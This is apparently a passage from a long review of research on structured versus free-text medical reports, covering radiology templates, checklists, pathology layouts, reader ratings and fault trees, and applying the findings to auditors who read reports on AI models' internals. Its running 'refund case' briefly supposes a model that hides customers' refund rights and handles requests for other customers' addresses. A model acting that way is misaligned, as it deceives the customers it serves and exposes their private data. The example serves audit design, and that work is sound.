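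Using a model that was often wrong would have tested for the opposite problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This model agreed with the experts more closely than any participant did, so the study could reveal little about how well people catch an AI's mistakes. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.71 came from giving people mostly correct answers, not from the layout, which was the same in both sessions.

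### Checklists for injuries

In 2014, two studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested checklist templates on CT scans of injured patients, with different results. In the neck scan study mentioned earlier, by Lin, Powell and Kagetsu, the checklist did not reduce missed fractures. One likely reason is that residents reading a crash victim's neck scan are already looking for fractures. A checklist can help more with the parts of the scan they might otherwise ignore.

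The other study concerned scans of the face. Nobel and colleagues summarize it as finding no improvement in accuracy, but the researchers had presented less favorable results at a conference two years earlier. *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach* (Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues, 2012) compared two training programs before and after the checklist was introduced, counting a miss when a senior radiologist later had to add an important finding to a resident's report.

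Residents used the checklist in 85% of reports in the program that required it and in fewer than 3% in the program that only recommended it. In the first program, the share of scans with a miss rose from 15.7% of 813 scans to 27.2% of 404, and the share with a missed injury rose from 6.6% to 10.2%. In the second, the share with a miss rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, which could have been chance. Half of the 18 residents who answered a survey said the checklist hindered their search.

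Almost nobody in the second program used the checklist, so it provides a useful comparison. If misses rose a little there too, something else may have changed, and the checklist may account for only part of the rise in the first program. For example, the researchers compared a full year with the following six months, and residents gain experience during a year. Senior radiologists may also have begun to check reports more strictly once they had a list of what the reports should contain. Within the first program, however, the 62 reports written without the checklist had a miss rate of 21%, which implies a rate of about 28% for those written with it. Residents chose whether to use the checklist, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

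Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, offer a possible explanation for the residents' complaint. They studied "satisfaction of search," the tendency to overlook further abnormalities after finding one. They compared twenty people who read 57 chest X-rays using a checklist with an earlier group who had described aloud what they were looking at in the same images. The checklist group detected abnormalities less well, with an average score of 0.68 compared with 0.75 for the earlier group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that a checklist imposes someone else's search strategy, while people who describe their own search can follow their usual one.

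The comparison was between two experiments with different participants, so it could mean that talking through a search helps, not that a checklist hurts. A later experiment, *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, had people work through a checklist aloud. When the researchers added a nodule to an X-ray, the participants still became more reluctant to report the other abnormalities in it.

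### Misses that a field did not prevent

People can also give wrong answers on a form that covers the right things. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (2018), Bink, Benner and colleagues examined MRI scans of 60 patients with newly diagnosed brain tumors. Bink, a neuroradiologist with 15 years of experience, filled in a 21-item template for each patient without seeing the original report. She then compared her answers with the free-text reports her colleagues had written during routine work.

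In 30% of cases, the free-text reports did not mention whether the tumor affected a critical area of the brain, and in 85% they did not mention the volume of the brain. Unlike the ultrasound trial, this comparison recorded omissions and contradictions separately. The two reports contradicted each other in no more than 5% of cases for any item. The free-text reports were therefore less complete than the template reports, but there is little sign that the information they did include was less correct.

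The structured reports lacked three findings that the free-text ones included: a second, 4.5 mm tumor on the nerve for hearing and balance, a bulge in the wall of an artery, and a small stroke. The form had asked about the number of tumors, the state of the blood vessels and the type of signal that reveals a recent stroke. Bink and colleagues think the template changed how the radiologist looked at the scan. Once she had filled in the list, she may have felt finished and put less effort into looking for anything else.

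Three misses in 60 patients is a small number, and the form may not have caused them. Two radiologists working together wrote the free-text reports, while Bink worked alone and without the patient's clinical history. She also judged the comparison herself, and there was no independent standard for deciding which report was right. She had helped design the form, though a designer who likes the form has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

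Most errors in radiology reports may arise before the radiologist starts filling in the form. A radiologist who has missed a nodule will enter "none" in the nodule field as confidently as one who has checked thoroughly. *Errors in oncology CT* (Gormly, Brown and Agarwal, 2024) reviewed 134 cancer reports from an Australian database of errors. The radiologist had failed to detect something in 96% of them, and 92 of the reports had used a cancer template. The researchers found no significant link between templates and errors, but a database that contains only errors is a poor source for comparing error rates.

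### Forms that helped and forms that hurt

Both the ultrasound template and the stroke software had users click through options, so menus alone don't explain why one raised scores and the other lowered them. A more likely reason is how easily each form let users leave something out. In Aachen, the eight fields stayed on the screen, and participants could answer each with one choice. With the stroke software, residents had to open a topic and assemble a sentence to record a finding, so skipping it was easier. People will probably record less if a form makes recording harder than speaking.

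Familiarity with the form probably matters too. The Aachen template was already in clinical use at the hospital, whereas the residents who reported facial injuries had to switch to a checklist at short notice, and 11 of 18 found the change difficult. According to Nobel and colleagues' summary, the 2014 paper on that checklist recommends focused training, a more flexible list and time to adjust. A study may therefore exaggerate the harm if it measures errors in the first months after a form is introduced, or exaggerate the benefit if it trains only the template group.

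The results depended at least as much on the outcome researchers measured as on the form. Templates did best when writers scored points for mentioning healthy structures. When the score depended on correctly identifying disease, the empty template in Aachen made no clear difference and the facial checklist may have done harm. The neck checklist is a partial exception, because residents who used it missed fewer of the findings they were not already looking for.

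These experiments suggest that a writer should search before filling in the form. Bink and colleagues also recommend checking, after completing the template, for anything it did not cover. An analyst studying a model's internals could examine the 31 conversations in which the pattern appeared and note what they had in common before opening the form. The analyst would then have written the note about requests for other customers' addresses before finding that the form had no field for it. The form would also need a space for the analyst's own words, or the note might be lost during recording, as findings were in the stroke trial.

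## Experiments on what readers find and remember

The best medical evidence on how an auditor might read a finished report comes from experiments that give readers the same findings in different layouts. The few that exist seem to disagree. Two found no difference between prose and structured reports, one found a large difference in what readers remembered, and several pathology studies found that moving or deleting a single line could make readers much slower or less accurate.

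### Answering questions with the report open

In *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005) rewrote 12 free-text reports from their hospital's archive in structured form, keeping the content the same. Sixteen senior medical students each read six reports as free text and the other six in structured form, and answered ten multiple-choice questions about each. They could go back to the report as often as they liked, according to AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency*.

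On average, the students answered 8.35 of the ten questions correctly and took 351 seconds per case. Format made no significant difference to their score, their time or the number of correct answers they gave per minute, but most of them preferred the structured reports. Sistrom told Diagnostic Imaging that the researchers had expected the structured reports to be faster to use and slightly less accurate (*Structured reporting fails to provide advantage over narrative format*).

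The students consulted the report about 13 times per case for abdominal scans and 11 times for head scans, which is more than once per question. The experiment therefore measured how well people can look up a fact once a question has named it. A student who couldn't find the answer in a paragraph could reread the paragraph, so an awkward layout would probably slow students down before it lowered their scores.

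Krupinski, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of radiology report format on reading time and comprehension*, tested 20 radiologists and internal medicine physicians. Some were residents and some were attendings, who have finished their training. The researchers prepared three CT reports, each in three formats: prose, structured text arranged by organ, and structured text arranged by clinical importance. The versions of each report contained the same information and differed in length by no more than about 10%, according to Ridley, in *One-size-fits-all radiology reports may not please everyone*. After each report, the readers answered ten true-or-false questions.

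Format had no significant effect on reading time or on the share of correct answers. Radiologists scored higher than internal medicine physicians, and residents spent 20.9 seconds less per report than attendings. Krupinski commented that the residents were either faster readers or skimming. But each group had only about five people. The attending radiologists were the slowest group, and four of the five were men with an average age of 76.5, so their slowness may have had little to do with experience.

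Ridley's p-values match an analysis of 180 separate readings, the number 20 people would produce if each read all three cases in all three formats. If so, they read about each patient three times within a session of 20 to 30 minutes. By the third reading, they would have known about the gallstones whatever the layout, which could have hidden part of any benefit from structure.

*How does radiology report format impact reading time, comprehension and visual scanning?* (Krupinski, Reiner and Siegel, 2014) describes a later version of the experiment with eye tracking, which again found no effect of format on reading time or score. However, readers moved through the prose more regularly and jumped between sections more in both structured formats. They may have been using the headings to go straight to what they wanted, or looking for connections that the prose made explicit.

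### The differences these experiments could have missed

Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck conclude that the two formats are "equally efficient and accurate." A non-significant result is weaker than that, because a small experiment often misses a real difference. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a difference of a given size the experiment's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When each format has n independent readings, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

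smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

The standard deviation measures how much results vary from one reading to the next. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. Sixteen students who each read six reports per format produced 96 readings per format, so √(2/n) is 0.144. With the averages and standard deviations from AuntMinnie's article, this gives:

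| Outcome | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 8.35 | 1.52 | 0.6 |
| Seconds per case | 351 | 108 | 44 |
| Correct answers per minute | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

These figures are approximate. The researchers' own analysis could separate out differences in student speed and case difficulty, which would have made it more sensitive. It would have been less sensitive if structure had helped some students and hindered others, but AuntMinnie reports no sign of that.

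Sistrom told Diagnostic Imaging that he could have detected very small differences, and that the ones he found were smaller still. That is fair for time, where the detectable difference of 44 seconds is about an eighth of the average, but less fair for accuracy, because the students got only 1.65 questions wrong per case. A format that prevented 0.6 of those errors would have removed about a third of them, and the experiment would still have had a one in five chance of missing the improvement. An effect that large is unlikely, since the observed differences were tiny. The data would normally be consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.4 questions or 30 seconds in either direction.

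The time per case also included reading the questions and choosing between the answers, which could have hidden a small saving in search time. If structure saved students two seconds per lookup, it would have saved about 25 seconds per case, and the experiment would have detected that only about one time in three. Two seconds hardly matter to a physician with one question about one patient, but they would add up to more than an hour for an auditor who had to check 2,000 findings about a model.

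We can make a similar estimate for Krupinski and colleagues' experiment from the 20.9-second gap between residents and attendings. Ridley gives an F statistic of 33.4 for this gap. With two groups, the gap divided by its standard error equals the square root of F, so the standard error was 20.9 / √33.4, or 3.6 seconds. A comparison of two formats has a third of the readings in each group instead of half, which raises the standard error to 4.4 seconds and makes the smallest detectable difference about 12 seconds. The whole session allowed only two or three minutes per report, including the questions.

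By the same calculation for correct answers, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of format only if the effect was at least about as large as the gap between radiologists and internal medicine physicians. It would usually have failed to detect an effect half that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from structure but weak evidence against a moderate one.

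Neither calculation accounts for the choice of reports. Krupinski and colleagues used three reports, all on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. More readers would not have shown whether the result holds for other kinds of report.

### Remembering a report that is no longer there

Bryan Buckley and colleagues at Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin, who published their study in 2018, took the report away before asking about it. They advertised an online survey to 6,405 physicians, surgeons and medical students in Ireland, and 148 completed it. Each respondent read four invented reports, with no time limit, and then answered multiple-choice questions without being able to go back. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports*, an article on the team's 2017 conference talk, gives these results:

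| | Unstructured reports | Structured reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings recalled | 65.1% | 82.7% |
| Correct diagnosis chosen | 81.9% | 93.8% |

These differences are large and statistically significant, but the two formats contained different findings. The unstructured reports described CT scans of the heart's arteries and of the abdomen, while the structured ones described a brain MRI and a chest CT. If the first two cases were harder to remember, the results would show the same pattern even if structure had no benefit.

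Respondents did worst on the heart report. Only 51% identified both of its critical findings, an area of dead muscle at the tip of the left ventricle and a nodule in the right lung. Someone reading about a heart may not expect a lung nodule, and could forget it in any layout. If the 65.1% is a simple average of the two unstructured reports, respondents scored about 79% on the abdominal report, close to the 82.7% for the structured reports. Most of the gap between the formats would then come from the heart report.

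Buckley suggested that structure helps most with complex scans, but the heart result fits equally well with complex scans being harder to remember. The team had 148 respondents, so it could be confident that people remembered some of these four reports better than others, but it could be much less confident about why, because there were only two reports in each format.

The respondents also knew what the researchers were testing. They read on the survey's opening page, *Structured Radiology Reporting*, that the survey aimed to measure how a structured report affects recall, and how such a report differs from free text. About 2% of the people contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

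Structure could plausibly still help readers remember a report, even if tests with the report open show no benefit. Readers with the report open can search for the answer after they see the question, while those working from memory must already have noticed the important facts without knowing which ones would matter. A finding may be easier to notice on its own line than in the middle of a paragraph, and someone who remembers a heading for the lungs may then remember what was under it. Grouping may help too. In *Synoptic Reporting*, a review of pathology research, Renshaw, Mena-Allauca and colleagues (2018) suggest that readers understand related items more easily when the layout lets them take in several as one unit, which psychologists call chunking.

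None of these experiments tested the explanation directly. To do that, researchers would have to present the same reports in both formats and let only some readers look back. Krupinski and colleagues' results may even be evidence against the explanation. They timed the reading separately from the questions, so their readers may have answered from memory. But true-or-false questions require little recall, especially about a patient whose report the reader has already seen twice.

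An auditor who writes a verdict with the report open is working much like the Florida students. An auditor who reads reports on several models in the morning and discusses them at a meeting in the afternoon is more like the Irish respondents, so structure may be more likely to help.

### Finding one item on the page

Pathology researchers have measured the effects of layout more precisely by timing how long readers take to find a particular item. In one quiz, the reader saw a phrase, pressed a key to bring up the report, and entered whether the phrase was in it. Most of these experiments compared one synoptic layout with another, so they show which details of a structured report matter to its readers but can't show whether structure is better than prose.

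Readers find information faster when an item and its answer are on the same line, as in "Tumor size: 5.5 cm," than when the answer is on the line below. The *Synoptic Reporting* review describes a gain in speed from this change, but not in accuracy. In *College of American Pathologists Cancer Protocols*, Strickland-Marmol, Muro-Cacho and colleagues (2016) showed people from several health care professions the same report on fallopian tube cancer in different layouts. They extracted information more accurately and efficiently from columned formats than from justified ones. CAP mentions that answers on the same line may be easier to read, but it accepts both arrangements, and one of its approved sample reports places most answers below their items.

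Putting several related answers on one line can also help. Pathologists grade the two most common growth patterns in a prostate cancer, add the grades to get a Gleason score, and sometimes report a third pattern. Renshaw, Mena-Allauca and Gould (2016), in *Reporting Gleason grade/score in synoptic reports of radical prostatectomies*, tested ways of presenting these numbers on 16 people, including doctors, cancer registrars and people with no medical background. Readers were 24% faster with everything on one line than with four separate lines, and their accuracy rose from 97% to 100%, but only seven of the 16 preferred the single line.

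The largest effect came from removing a "Not applicable" line. The standard layout included this line when a tumor had no third pattern to report. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy fell from 97% to 72%, and readers took 63% longer. Without the line, a reader has to search the rest of the report and then decide what the omission means.

Participants in Strickland-Marmol and colleagues' experiment also made wrong assumptions about items that the report did not include. AuntMinnieEurope cites an earlier survey in which half of the clinicians believed that the radiologist had not looked at organs the report did not mention. These results are a reason to value the negative findings that templates add, which can look like padding when researchers only count them. In the refund case, if the analyst had looked for other explanations and found none, a line saying so would spare the auditor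 a guess.

According to the *Synoptic Reporting* review, readers took longer to read "involved" and "uninvolved" than "positive" and "free," and confused them much more often. They also sometimes overlooked the words "no" and "not." Four of CAP's seven approved sample reports nevertheless describe margins as "uninvolved." Readers were faster when items stayed in the same order from report to report. Bold type had little effect on speed and did not necessarily reduce errors.

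In a short report of eight items, readers were faster with a single column of answers and no headings. Experienced readers ran down the answers when each one was recognizable by itself, whereas less experienced readers checked the heading first. Someone who reads prostate reports every day, for example, doesn't need a heading to recognize "3+4=7". An auditor new to interpretability would probably need a heading for almost everything.

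Two differences help explain why 16 readers were enough to show clear effects here, while 16 students in Florida showed none. Deleting the line had a very large effect, and the quizzes timed little besides the search, whereas the Florida students' average of 35 seconds per question also included reading and choosing an answer. The two results are compatible if layout changes how fast people find a fact but has little effect on whether they find it, except when they have to infer the fact from a gap in the report.

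### Reading without a question in mind

Nearly all of these experiments asked about particular facts. A reader who is asked about a lung nodule learns from the question that nodules matter. Physicians and auditors often get no such hint. In the refund case, anyone asked how many of the 31 conversations concerned other customers' addresses would look for that number in the prose and find it, but an auditor deciding only whether the model hides refund rights might never think to look for it.

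Participants in an experiment also tend to read what they are given, whereas some physicians often read only a report's conclusion, so better headings in the body can't help them. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, a 2026 survey of 1,250 physicians in France, 60.3% said they frequently read the whole report and 17.4% said they frequently read only the conclusion. Seven percent admitted making a medical error because they had not read a report carefully. Among Krupinski and colleagues' readers, 40% of the attending radiologists and 60% of each of the other groups said they focused mainly on the impression, the short summary of the radiologist's conclusions.

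In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment* (2026), urologists found it easier to extract information from structured ultrasound reports than from free text, but they made comparable clinical decisions and surgical plans with both formats.

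## Readers' ratings of structured and free-text reports

The testicular ultrasound study asked urologists for their opinions but didn't time them or test their understanding. Many studies of report formats likewise collect only ratings, because asking people to rate a report is far easier than testing them on it. In most of these studies, readers prefer structured reports. For example, *Structured Versus Non‐Structured Reporting of Inflammatory Bowel Disease Imaging*, a systematic review, found a consistent preference for structured reports across six studies. But in a 2026 study of prostate cancer scans, physicians rated free text higher on most questions. Other research also gives reason to doubt that people prefer the format they use best.

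### Higher ratings for structure

In *Improving Communication of Diagnostic Radiology Findings through Structured Reporting* (2011), Schwartz, Panicek and colleagues asked 11 physicians at a New York cancer center to rate 330 reports on CT scans of the body. Six worked in radiology, and five were surgeons and oncologists. Each read 15 free-text and 15 structured reports and scored them from 1 to 10. Structured reports averaged 8.33 for satisfaction with the content and 8.25 for clarity, compared with 7.61 and 7.45 for free text. The surgeons and oncologists gave full marks for content to 24 structured reports and no free-text ones.

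The physicians also graded how far each report advanced the patient's case, for example from a list of possible diagnoses to a single one. On this five-grade scale, free-text reports averaged 4.11 and structured reports 4.27, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians liked the structured reports more but did not clearly find them more useful, although the high free-text grades left little room for improvement.

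The two sets of reports described different patients. The free-text reports came from the first half of 2009 and the structured ones from the months after the department introduced its templates. Sixteen teams of specialists had advised on those templates, so the reports' content may have improved along with their layout. One of the raters, a radiologist with 25 years of experience, was also an author of the study.

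*Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting* (Schnitzer, Biechele and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Two dentists judged that all of the structured reports and 29% of the free-text reports contained enough information for a clinical decision. They found a key feature missing from 3% of the structured reports and 96% of the free-text reports. Average trust was 5.97 out of 6 for structured reports and 4.27 for free text.

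However, various radiologists had written the free-text reports during 13 years of routine work, while a single dentist, who also developed the questionnaire, wrote all the structured ones for the study. Radiologists seldom read these images, which dentists read all the time, so a dentist writing free text might have scored nearly as well as the one using the template. The raters' profession also matters, because more than half of the patients were being considered for a transplant, and their doctors mainly needed to know about hidden dental infections. A transplant physician might have been satisfied with a short answer that a dentist found incomplete.

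#### The same findings, rearranged by a language model

In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, Busch, Marka and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only the format. Radiologists wrote five free-text reports on invented cancer patients, and Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout rearranged each one to fit a template. The model was instructed to preserve the content and to enter "N/A" for anything the original did not mention. Two radiologists then checked the results against the originals.

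Twenty-four medical students, 22 radiologists, 12 radiology technologists and eight oncologists rated the reports for 12 qualities on a nine-point scale. The structured reports scored significantly higher on 11 of them. The largest difference was in ease of finding information, which scored 6.0 for free-text reports and 7.1 for structured ones. General readability scores were close, at 6.5 for free-text reports and 6.8 for structured ones.

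Readers also rated the structured reports as more complete (7.2, up from 6.5), although the model was supposed to add nothing. A page with a heading for every topic may look thorough even when some entries are "N/A", so readers' ratings of completeness can change without any change in the number of items reported.

All readers rated the free-text reports first and the structured ones at least four weeks later, with a median gap of 56 days. Because of this fixed order, the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of doing the task a second time. If readers gave scores half a point higher the second time because they knew the questionnaire and remembered something about the cases, the structured reports would score half a point higher even if the format made no difference. Had half the readers started with the structured reports, the free-text reports would have gained the same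 half point in that group, and the order effect would have canceled out in the averages. Half a point is a lot here, since the largest difference for the readers as a whole was only 1.1.

Busch and colleagues reasonably argue that if readers had raised all their scores by the same amount, readability scores should have risen too. But the readers could see that the second set of reports had a new layout, and some may have raised their scores for organization because they guessed what the researchers were interested in.

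The evidence of a benefit is weakest for the eight oncologists, who would use such reports to choose a treatment. They showed no significant gain on any question. Their average rating for ease of finding information rose only from 6.9 to 7.0. Their ratings for completeness and clinical usefulness rose by 0.9 and 0.8, about as much as for the readers as a whole, but eight people are too few to rule out chance. The gains were clearest among the technologists, who gave structured reports significantly higher scores on all 12 questions. They had worked for almost 20 years on average, but Busch and colleagues think they had less practice at navigating free-text reports.

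### Higher ratings for free text

Biechele, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT in prostate cancer*, studied reports on 50 patients at a university hospital in Munich. PSMA is a protein that prostate cancer cells carry in large amounts. Before the scan, patients receive a radioactive tracer that binds to it, so cancer usually shows up as an area of high uptake. A urologist and a nuclear medicine physician each rated a free-text and a structured report for every patient:

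| | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 6 | 5.46 | 4.71 |
| Trust, out of 6 | 5.77 | 4.90 |
| Relevant information missing | 36% | 54% |
| Sufficient detail for surgical planning | 83% | 55% |
| Information easy to extract | 69% | 50% |
| Very time-consuming to interpret | 2% | 13% |
| Referring physician's main question answered | 98% | 97% |

The researchers made the structured reports by entering the free-text ones into menu-based software, without looking at the scans again. This conversion could lose information but could hardly add any, so the study couldn't detect whether a template helps radiologists notice more in a scan. The higher rate of missing information reflects what the conversion lost or made harder to find, and doesn't show that radiologists omit more when they use a template from the start.

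The free-text reports were also unusually good. Two senior physicians had reviewed every report, and the hospital's guidelines already divided the text by region of the body, with headings such as "Neck" and "Thorax". These reports come close to level 1 in Nobel and colleagues' classification, so the study compared lightly structured reports with more heavily structured ones.

With only two raters, one person's taste could have had a large effect. Trust in the structured reports varied much more than trust in free text (standard deviation 1.52 versus 0.58). Either some conversions were much worse than others, or the two raters disagreed about them.

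#### What the conversion did to patient A's report

The paper prints both reports on patient A, a 78-year-old man whose prostate cancer had spread to his lymph nodes after surgery. He had since received hormone treatment and radiotherapy. According to the caption of his latest scan, the nodes had shrunk markedly and no longer took up the tracer. The two reports differ in several places:

| | Free text | Structured |
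|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, in the conclusion | "without significant PSMA expression" | "with malignancy-typical increased PSMA expression," though less than before |
| Overall change, in the conclusion | Complete regression | Regression |
| Liver cyst | Segment III | Segment II |
| Lung nodules | Two, each with a size and location | Several in the right lung, with one size |
| General appearance of the spine and central skeleton | Not mentioned | Normal for his age |

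The difference in the first row changes the meaning of the report. The free-text conclusion is that the known metastases no longer show significant signs of active cancer, but in the structured report they still look malignant. A careful reader would learn from the next sentence that uptake had fallen, but would probably still conclude that the treatment had only partly worked. The physician might then consider changing a treatment that was working well, or adding a radioactive drug that targets PSMA.

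The structured report seems to describe how the nodes look and how they have changed as separate items. Whoever filled in the template may have chosen the usual description of a metastasis and relied on the second item to convey the improvement. This mistake was avoidable within the format. The structured report on another patient, patient B, describes his treated metastases as "without increased PSMA expression," so the template or one of its free-text fields could have recorded the same for patient A.

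The liver has eight numbered segments, and II and III are neighbors. Naming the wrong one makes little difference for a harmless cyst, but it could mislead a surgeon about a tumor. The error may also have occurred when the authors prepared the reports for publication. In the last row, the structured report includes a reassuring statement about the skeleton that is missing from the original, which breaks the rule that the conversion could not add information. The same stock phrase appears in patient B's report, although he had healing fractures in two ribs.

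The free-text report is flawed too. It concludes that the nodes had shrunk markedly, but the only node it measures was 0.5 cm across on both dates. The structured report gives only the new measurement, so its readers can't notice the discrepancy.

A completeness count would not capture most of these differences, because both reports cover the nodes, the cyst and the lungs. The raters would also have had trouble detecting them, since they had no access to the scans. They sometimes overlooked or forgave flaws that were visible in the text. Patient B's structured report repeats four sentences about the heart and chest vessels, yet both raters gave his two reports equally high ratings.

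### Easier to read but less trusted

*Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment* falls between these results. An overlapping team used the same software to convert free-text reports on 65 patients into structured ones. Four urologists rated both versions and found 97.3% of the structured reports easy to read, compared with 10.0% of the free-text ones. But they considered the information adequate for choosing between surgery and other treatment in 85.7% of the structured reports and 84.9% of the free-text ones.

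The urologists indicated whether each report would have supported a treatment choice, but they did not choose any treatments. Their standards differed, and one urologist marked every report, structured or free-text, as insufficient for planning surgery because the decision also required other tests, such as blood tests for tumor markers. Without this urologist's answers, the share of reports rated sufficient for surgical planning rises from 61.4% to 81.0% for structured reports and from 63.3% to 83.1% for free text.

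The structured reports were easier to read, but the urologists trusted them less (4.92 out of 6, compared with 5.22 for free text). The researchers suggest that the short template made the reports look less thorough. For example, it had no standard fields for calcifications or the pattern of blood vessels.

The urologists' overall ratings differed by hospital. Both Munich urologists rated the structured reports higher than the free-text ones (5.82 against 5.55, and 5.63 against 5.38), while both Mannheim urologists rated them lower (3.97 against 4.72, and 4.32 against 4.55). All four read the same reports, so the reports cannot explain the disagreement. The template came from the Munich hospital's radiology department, and the Munich urologists may have been used to that style.

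### Why the ratings disagree

| Study | How the structured reports came about | Raters | Better overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Radiologists dictated them for different patients | 11 physicians | Structured |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | A dentist wrote them from the same images | 2 dentists | Structured |
| Busch and colleagues | A language model converted the free text | 66 readers | Structured |
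| Testicular ultrasound study | Researchers converted the free text with menus | 4 urologists | No clear difference |
| Biechele and colleagues | Researchers converted the free text with menus | 2 physicians | Free text |

Conversion alone can't explain the pattern, because readers liked the reports that the language model converted from existing text. Length may also matter. Biechele and colleagues describe their template as comprehensive rather than minimalist, and think it made the reports longer and more fragmented. The ultrasound template was short, which probably helped readers find information but left them wondering what it had omitted. A designer who shortens a template to make it readable may therefore need to state what the report does not cover.

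Templates may also work best for narrow questions. An ultrasound scan of a testicular lump mainly has to show whether the lump looks malignant, whereas the prostate scans covered the body from skull to mid-thigh, in patients at very different stages of treatment. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study of MRI scans for rectal cancer, a much narrower task than reporting the prostate scans, in which 94% of structured reports and 38% of free-text ones were sufficient for surgical planning. That is almost the reverse of the 55% and 83% for the prostate scans. But Schwartz's readers also preferred structured reports on large parts of the body. Their department had 43 templates for different kinds of CT scan, so a hospital may be able to handle a broad range of questions by using many narrow templates.

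Expertise seems to matter as well, though it is hard to separate from a person's role. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey at a neuroscience center, 45.8% of 59 clinicians preferred structured reports tailored to the context in a stroke scenario, compared with 9.5% of 21 neuroradiologists. The neuroradiologists know how to read narrative reports, but they also have to write the reports and may have been thinking of the extra work. Some radiologists do favor structure. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, 14 of 18 radiologists were very satisfied with a structured report, and none were very satisfied with the free-text version. But these radiologists sat on the panel that developed the template, and they compared only one pair of reports.

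Familiarity could push ratings in either direction. Schwartz's physicians had at least six months of experience with both formats. The two raters of the prostate reports worked at the hospital whose free-text style they were judging, which Biechele and colleagues list as a possible bias. An auditor who has never read a report on a model's internals lacks this familiarity, and in that respect is more like the technologists than the oncologists. Such an auditor would probably welcome headings but could still misread the text under them.

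### Whether people prefer what works best

*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) tested whether preference tracks performance for computer systems in general, using raw data from 73 studies that measured both in the same people. The correlation between effectiveness, such as making few errors, and satisfaction, such as preferring a system, was only 0.164. Squaring it shows that the two measures share less than 3% of their variation. Satisfaction was about as weakly related to speed, with a correlation of 0.196.

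*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) gives more reason to trust ratings. It presents evidence that a general quality of usability underlies both objective and subjective measures. If so, a format that people strongly dislike probably has something wrong with it. But even then, a small difference in ratings isn't necessarily a reliable guide to which format causes fewer errors.

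In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) showed 34 physicians the interim results of invented clinical trials and asked them to decide whether to stop each trial for an unplanned analysis or continue collecting data. One treatment worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, so the researchers considered stopping correct. None of the physicians noticed that every display used the same data.

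Physicians made the correct decision 82% of the time with a display that showed each patient as a small block, and 68% of the time with a table. Yet 21 physicians preferred the table and none preferred the blocks, which eight of them openly scorned. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance, and because stopping was always the right answer, a display that merely alarmed people would have scored well. Still, the results give no sign that the physicians' favorite display was the best one.

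The wording of the table made a bigger difference. Physicians decided correctly in 93% of cases when the table gave treatments' failure rates, but in only 47% when it gave their success rates. Auditors in the refund case might similarly reach different verdicts depending on whether a field gives the number of conversations in which the model withheld information or the number in which it did not, even though each number can be calculated from the other.

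Prose has also led to better decisions than a format readers preferred. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of 40 doctors and nurses in neonatal intensive care. They chose more of the appropriate actions when they read a written summary of a baby's condition than when they saw graphs. They were equally fast with both, and most preferred the graphs. Because the study compared prose with graphs rather than with a template, it provides little evidence about headings, but it does show that experienced staff can misjudge which presentation helps them.

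*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with 35 staff and added summaries written by a computer program. Summaries by human experts again led to better decisions than graphs, but the program's summaries were only about as good as the graphs. The experts had left out false readings, such as the sudden drop when a probe falls off, and kept to the obvious changes. Their choice of what to report may have helped as much as the use of sentences.

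In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways for an AI system to explain its lung disease diagnoses to 22 physicians. Highlighted text was the most popular, with eight votes, and had the highest trust rating, 4.17 out of 5. One reason physicians gave for choosing it was that it was the most familiar format. Tables got only three votes and the lowest trust rating, 3.02, but physicians finished fastest with them. Accuracy was between 95.5% and 97.3% for all four formats. The physicians had only three answers to choose from and got almost everything right, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in accuracy.

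In rounds where the researchers made the AI give wrong suggestions more often, the physicians' average trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72, a larger drop than any difference between formats. These physicians had read each patient's history, test results and imaging findings before they saw the AI's answer, so they could recognize many of its mistakes. The raters of the prostate reports had only the text, as does an auditor who receives a report without access to the model, and that auditor's trust may depend more on the report's style than on whether it is right.

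## Experiments in which a checklist or a filled-in answer misled its user

People who rate a report can be wrong about whether it helps them, so a better test is to compare the decisions they make with and without structure. Psychologists and accounting researchers have run such tests since the 1970s, mostly with lists of possible causes or warning signs. In several of these experiments people made worse judgments with the list, although in others a similar list helped.

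### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems." The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

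The second group should have counted all the cars with unlisted faults under "all other problems," but their estimate for that branch was higher by only about half the correct amount. People who were not mechanics fell even further short.

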